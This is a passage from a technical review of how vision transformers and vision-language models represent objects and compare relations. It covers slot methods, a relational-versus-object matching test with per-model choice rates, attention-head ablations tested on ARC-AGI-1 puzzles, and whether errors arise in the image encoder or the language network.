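Grouping can also be built into the architecture. Slot methods compress an image's patch tokens into a few vectors called slots, each meant to represent one object. Kapl and colleagues trained slots on top of DINOv2, replacing 256 patch tokens with seven slots, and tested whether small networks could then answer questions about unseen combinations of properties.

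The slots helped most when the rest of the system was weak. On one set of scenes with a moderate range of training combinations, they raised the accuracy of a two-layer answering network from 58.8% to 71.1%, but that of a five-layer network only from 70.3% to 73.3%. With the widest range of combinations, the five-layer network scored higher with the original patch tokens (85.4%) than with slots (82.5%). Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots are better when data, variety or computation is limited.

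*Lost in the Slots* (Dey, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favorable result for slots with large pretrained language models as the answering networks. Slots did worse than patch tokens overall, especially at locating a described object. With one language model, DINOv2's patch tokens scored 65.5 on this task, while the best slot method scored 43.9.

To find out why, Dey and colleagues kept the regions the slots had found but replaced each slot with the average of the original patch vectors in its region. For one method with seven slots, accuracy in predicting an object's category rose from 49.1% to 61.2%, so the slots had lost information that their patches still contained. For another method, the replacement made almost no difference. The slots also separated objects less well than a probe on the original patch tokens.

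The two studies are compatible if added structure mainly makes up for limited training. The same-different network trained from scratch is an extreme case of limited training, with 6,400 images and 32 kinds of object, so its large gains may not carry over to a model like DINOv2. The slot results also show that an added perceptual stage can do harm if it discards details that the later layers need.

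## Applying the tests to vision-language models

The models in the previous experiments were image networks that researchers had trained to answer "same" or "different". Vision-language models answer questions about images in words, and researchers usually test them without fine-tuning them on the task, so the models can't learn a shortcut from task-specific training images. But an unexpected answer is harder to explain, because the model may have interpreted the question in a way the researchers didn't intend.

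### Two places where the comparison can happen

A vision-language model has two main parts. An image encoder, usually a vision transformer, turns each image into tokens. A language network, also a transformer, then processes these tokens together with the words of the question. In most of these models, each token in the language network can receive information only from the tokens before it.

If both objects are in one image, the encoder can compare them before the language network receives any input. If they are in separate images, open models generally encode each image by itself, so the language network has to make the comparison. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) checked that Qwen3-VL-8B encodes images separately by altering one image and finding that the encoder's output for the other did not change.

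### A choice between a relation and familiar objects

*Matching Object or Relation?* is the closest counterpart to the work on vision transformers. Minegishi and colleagues show a model four separate images. Two are samples that share a pattern and a made-up name, such as "XXX", and the model has to say which of the other two is also an XXX.

Suppose the samples show three blue circles and three red triangles, both arranged small, large, small. This is an ABA pattern, because the outer two sizes match and the middle one differs. The "relational match" shows three green squares, also small, large, small. The "object match" reuses a circle and two triangles from the samples but breaks the pattern. Patterns can involve color, size or both, which gives 25 relations in all.

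In the version for vision transformers, the model only reported whether two pairs showed the same relation. Here it chooses between an image that matches the relation and one with more familiar objects. Neither answer is strictly wrong, so Minegishi and colleagues report how often a model chooses the relational match and treat this as a preference. They show every trial in both answer orders, so a model that always answers "Image A" scores exactly 50%. A score well below 50% means that the model prefers the familiar objects.

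The layout also limits where the processing can happen. The encoder could detect the pattern within each image, but in models that encode images separately, only the language network can match the patterns across images.

### How often the models choose the relation

The table shows the rates for some of the models. "Step by step" means the prompt asked the model to reason in text before answering.

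| Model | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.2% | 83.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 26.3% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.3% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.3% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| InternVL3-38B | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 28.9% | 51.7% |

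The rate doesn't always rise with model size. The two smallest InternVL3 models score about 50%, the 8B model drops to 28.9%, and the 38B model reaches 100%. The 8B model may recognize familiar objects better than the smaller ones do but not yet prioritize the pattern.

A model could also score 100% by using a shortcut. The samples and the relational match each contain a single shape, while the object match mixes shapes, so the model could look for an image with one shape. When Minegishi and colleagues gave the object match a single shape too, the scores of the six models they retested changed by at most two points. This rules out the shortcut as an explanation for those models' answers.

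Harder relations lowered several of the strongest scores. In one version, the samples shared only the number of objects, so the model had to choose three green circles over five familiar red squares. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the matching number 99.0% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 93.0% and GPT-5.4 82.5%. Gemma-4-26B fell to 57.0%, although it had been almost perfect on patterns of color and size.

Random variation in the objects' colors and sizes also lowered accuracy. At the strongest setting, Gemma-4-26B and InternVL3-38B fell from about 100% to 92%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash fell from 99% to 86%. Some of this drop may be due to ambiguous images, because the strongest color noise can make a green object look almost yellow.

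### Measuring similarity layer by layer

Minegishi and colleagues used representational similarity analysis to see how the models represent the images. This method compares the pattern of similarities among a model's internal states with the pattern a hypothesis predicts.

At each layer of the language network, the test measures the similarity between the vectors for the last token of each image. Four images give six pairs. The relational hypothesis predicts high similarity between the relational match and both samples, and low similarity for the other four pairs. The object hypothesis makes the same prediction for the object match. A layer's score for each hypothesis is the correlation between the six measured similarities and the six predicted ones.

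For example, if the object match has a similarity of 0.9 to each sample and every other pair has 0.6, the object score is 1 and the relational score is −0.5. The relational score is negative because the two predictions are correlated at −0.5, so a high score on one tends to lower the other. Within a trial, the scores cross exactly where the samples become more similar, on average, to the relational match than to the object match.

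In Qwen3.5-4B and 9B, object similarity is higher in the early layers and relational similarity is higher in the later ones. The switch happens about 45% of the way through the network in the 4B model and about 30% of the way through in the 9B model. In the 0.8B model, object similarity stays higher throughout.

This order resembles the perceptual and relational stages in CLIP, but the evidence is weaker. The shortcut based on a single shape could affect the similarities even if it doesn't affect the answers, and Minegishi and colleagues report their control only for the answers. The candidate images also come after the samples, so their tokens can already contain information from them. The similarity might therefore reflect a comparison the model has already begun.

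All four images come before the instructions too. In a model where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the image tokens can't contain any information about the question. The crossover therefore reflects how the model organizes the images by default, and the model has to choose between them at later tokens.

The similarities change along with behavior in some cases. With size noise, the gap between the relational and object scores in the late layers of Gemma-4-E4B fell from 0.24 to 0.15, while its rate of relational choices fell from 78% to 69%. Adding objects to each image generally widened the largest gap between the scores and made the models choose the relation more often. InternVL3-14B fits this pattern less well because its largest gap correlated only weakly with the number of objects (0.15), even though its rate of relational choices rose from 10% with two objects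 to 83% with twenty.

### Removing the relational heads

Minegishi and colleagues next looked for attention heads that affect the choice in Gemma-4-26B. They ran each trial twice, first with the relational match as Image A and then with it as Image B. They then copied one head's output from the second run into the first, at the position where the model answers, and measured how much this shifted the model's preference between "A" and "B".

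Most heads had almost no effect. Head 12 in layer 28 of 30 moved the preference most strongly toward the second run's relational answer, which makes it a "relational head". Head 11 in layer 12 had the largest effect in the opposite direction, toward the object match. In five other models from three families, the strongest relational head was also in the second half of the network.

The correct letter differs between the two runs, so this test can't distinguish a head that compares patterns from one that only passes on the chosen letter. A head so close to the output might well only pass on the letter.

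Removing the top three relational heads lowers Gemma-4-26B's direct answers to chance but leaves its step-by-step answers at 100%. When only the strongest head is removed, the model still chooses the relation in 86.7% of direct answers. Each figure comes from 60 judgments, and there was no comparison with random heads on this task.

A plausible explanation for the difference is that the model, when it can write first, describes each image as "small, large, small" and then compares the descriptions. The text would provide the intermediate results that the heads otherwise have to pass on. Minegishi and colleagues do not determine the mechanism.

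Writing the coordinates of objects can change how a model processes an image. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) examined Molmo-7B, a model trained to write these coordinates one object at a time. As the model wrote each pair, its attention focused on the corresponding object, although its training had not directly required this. When the researchers replaced its attention for one object with its attention for a later one, the model continued from the later object and skipped those in between.

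Reasoning step by step might likewise make a model examine the samples one by one, but it doesn't always help. Qwen3.5-9B chose the relation 4 points less often when it reasoned first, and the two smallest InternVL3 models also did slightly worse.

### Testing the same heads on ARC-AGI-1

To check whether the relational heads are useful beyond this artificial task, Minegishi and colleagues tested Gemma-4-26B on 66 puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and Gemma-4-31B on 80. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few colored grids before and after a transformation, infers the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Each model's score was the share of cells it filled in correctly.

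In both models, removing the top three relational heads lowered accuracy more than removing three random heads. The answers here are grids, so the heads probably do more than pass on the letter "A" or "B".

The control is fairly weak, however, because the random sets excluded the five strongest heads of each kind, and most of the remaining heads had little effect on the original task. Removing three influential heads of any kind might do more damage than removing three of these weaker ones. Minegishi and colleagues specify three object heads for the same test but don't report the result, which would show whether the damage is specific to relational heads.

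Lower accuracy on ARC could also come from worse perception rather than worse reasoning. Wang, Huang and colleagues argue in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* that vision-language models fail these puzzles mainly because they perceive the grids poorly. If so, removing the heads could lower the score by making the models misread the colors or positions of cells.

### A pipeline or two competing routes

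Lepori and colleagues describe the two stages in vision transformers as a pipeline, in which the first stage supplies the object properties that the second compares. Minegishi and colleagues describe competing circuits for object matching and relational matching, with the stronger one determining the answer. Early object similarity followed by late relational similarity is consistent with both descriptions. Removing components can better distinguish between them.

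| Test | Pipeline | Competing routes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the relational heads | Answers fall to chance | The model chooses the object match |
| Remove early object information | Relational answers fail too | Relational answers survive or become more common |

Removing the relational heads from Gemma-4-26B reduced its performance to chance. This fits a pipeline better than a simple competition, in which the model should have chosen the object match nearly every time. But object matching may be too weak in this model to determine the answer by itself, since the intact model almost never chooses the object match. The model may also have started giving the same letter every time, which would produce exactly 50%.

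The weaker models provide better evidence for competition. Gemma-4-E2B chooses the object match in about 74% of direct answers. If its only problem were a broken relational stage, it should answer at chance. So object information must be able to influence its answers even when it doesn't successfully compare patterns.

Both descriptions could be partly right. The early layers may supply properties to the relational heads and also bias the model directly toward a familiar-looking answer. In CLIP, edits to a pair's "same" or "different" judgment began to work at the layer where edits to shape and color stopped working, which suggests that one stage ends where the next begins. But the same-different task had no familiar-looking alternative, so it could not show whether the early layers also bias the answer directly.

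Gemma-4-E2B would be a good model for the missing experiment. If removing its object heads raised the relational rate well above 50%, object matching would have been suppressing a relational answer the model could already produce. If the rate rose only to 50%, the model probably had no working relational route. Reporting which letter the model chooses in each order would also help separate random guessing from a fixed answer.

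### How the language network keeps objects apart

Both accounts assume that the language network can keep track of which color and size belong to which object. *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) found that vision-language models do this partly by using the objects' positions. In the main task, the model has to complete a description of an image. For example, it might be given an image of a red square, a blue circle and a green triangle, with a sentence that mentions only the square and the circle, and have to add the triangle.

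In Qwen2-VL, heads in layers 12 to 16 find the positions of the objects already mentioned. Heads in layers 18 and 19 then select the position of the remaining object, and heads in layers 20 to 27 use that position to retrieve its color and shape. Like an address, the position code identifies an object without describing it.

To test the addresses, the researchers replaced the code for "left" with the code for "right" for realistic images of two animals. All seven models then named the other animal's color in more than 79% of cases, whichever group of heads was edited. The researchers chose the edit strength and number of heads that worked best, so these rates may be somewhat inflated.

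The position codes become less reliable when objects share colors or shapes. In an earlier version of the study, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) tested Qwen2-VL on grids of nine or sixteen objects. When objects shared features, accuracy fell from 99% to 89% on the smaller grid and from 79% to 59% on the larger one. Replacing the weak position code with an average code from images with more distinct objects raised accuracy to 94% and 70%, recovering about half of the loss.

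Same-different tasks are the hardest case of this problem because two matching objects share every feature. Storing color and shape separately helps a model handle new combinations, but it also makes objects with shared features easier to confuse, which may contribute to the problem. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that similarities among objects in Qwen2.5-VL correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from separate codes for color and shape, compared with 0.63 for a single code per combination. When the model searched for a green T, its attention went mainly to distractors that shared one feature with it, such as a green L or a red T.

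Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, asked which part of the model supplies the positions. They showed models three colored squares in a row and asked, for example, for the color of the square to the left of another. Swapping the tokens of the left and right squares reliably changed the answer only when the researchers also swapped the strips of background around them. This combined swap changed the answer even when they made it before the first layer of the language network. The encoder therefore supplies most of the position information and spreads it across the background.

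They then erased this information by replacing each square's tokens with those of a square of the same color from the middle of an otherwise empty image, and replacing the background with an empty one. Accuracy fell but stayed above chance. Exchanging only the squares' tokens in the middle layers of the language network now changed the answer. The language network can evidently rebuild some of the order as a backup.

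The same design could test for competing routes in the relational task. Researchers would disable one route and check whether edits to the other then control the answer.

### Whether failures start in the encoder or the language network

When a model gives a wrong answer, the encoder may have missed something, or the language network may have failed to use what the encoder supplied. Most recent studies attribute more of the errors to the language network, but the proportion depends on the task and on how researchers decide whether the encoder supplied the necessary information.

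Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, asked LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, two older models with about seven billion parameters each, for the color, material or shape of an object in a photograph. They trained probes to detect whether the model's visual tokens contained the object and the correct property. By this measure, the tokens contained both in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's.

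Probes can detect evidence that isn't there, so the researchers also estimated how often theirs did this, using images in which the relevant object was harder to see. This gave lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%, assuming the altered images are a fair stand-in for missing evidence. As a further check, they increased the models' attention to the relevant object, which corrected errors twice as often when the probe had detected the evidence as when it hadn't.

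Prior expectations can also override the image. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested models on images of objects in unusual colors, such as a blue banana. How strongly a model encoded the unusual color barely predicted whether it would answer correctly (0.528, where 0.5 is chance). Whether it answered correctly usually depended on whether the visual evidence outweighed the prior expectation by the final layer.

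Other results suggest that the problem lies in the connection between the image encoder and the language network. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) recovered the positions of all data points with 100% accuracy from the image encoders, but with lower accuracy from the language networks. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), probes on the encoders of six models distinguished altered images from originals with 72% to 79% accuracy, although the models rarely changed their answers. This evidence is limited because chance was 50% and a probe can detect that an image has changed without recovering the information needed to answer the question.

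For comparisons between images, Zhang found two distinct faults. In one task, a shape in the first image was labeled, and the model had to find its exact copy among four shapes in the second. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 41% of the time. A direct comparison of its visual tokens found the correct copy every time, but that comparison was given the shapes' locations, which the model had to find itself. A fairer probe, given only the internal state at the point where the model answers, was right 64% of the time. The model had therefore made much of the comparison without using the result.

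Zhang also identified 32 heads that carry information from the first image to the second image's tokens. Spreading these heads' attention evenly over the first image lowered accuracy by 17.2 points, to about chance, while the same kind of change to other sets of heads lowered it by at most 3.6 points. These other sets are a stronger control than random heads alone because some of them had a similar amount of attention between the images to the 32 heads.

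The other fault appeared when the model had to match corresponding parts of different objects in photographs. The visual tokens contained useful information about these matches, but the heads compared the tokens only weakly, and the comparison had little effect on the answer. Training only the attention-directing parts of the 32 heads raised accuracy from 43.0% to 71.2%. But training the same number of random heads in the same layers raised it to 67.7%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on which heads in those layers were trained.

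In *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling*, Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav (2025) also attribute failures on abstract visual problems mainly to the language network. Most of the models they tested seemed unable to exceed the accuracy of a simple linear classifier that used the models' own visual tokens. In *Relational Visual Similarity* (2025), a model with a language network captured relational similarity between images better than fine-tuned versions of CLIP and DINO. The researchers credit the model's knowledge of the world, so the result doesn't show that image networks are bad at comparing shapes and colors.

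An image network can also develop more of these steps itself if it receives the question. *Language Elicits Emergent Symbol Processing in Vision Foundation Models* describes a vision transformer trained with language as an additional input. Its middle layers separated scenes that contained the relevant object from scenes that didn't, and it then located the object. The division between perception in the encoder and reasoning in the language network therefore depends partly on where the question enters the model.

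Wang and colleagues' perceptual explanation for ARC failures may also conflict less with these findings than it first appears. A model can misperceive a grid because its encoder loses the details or because its language network processes them incorrectly. Giving the model an accurate written description of the grid would bypass both problems, so better answers would not show which one was responsible. Researchers would also need to check whether the details are present in the encoder's output and whether restoring them in the language network corrects the answer.
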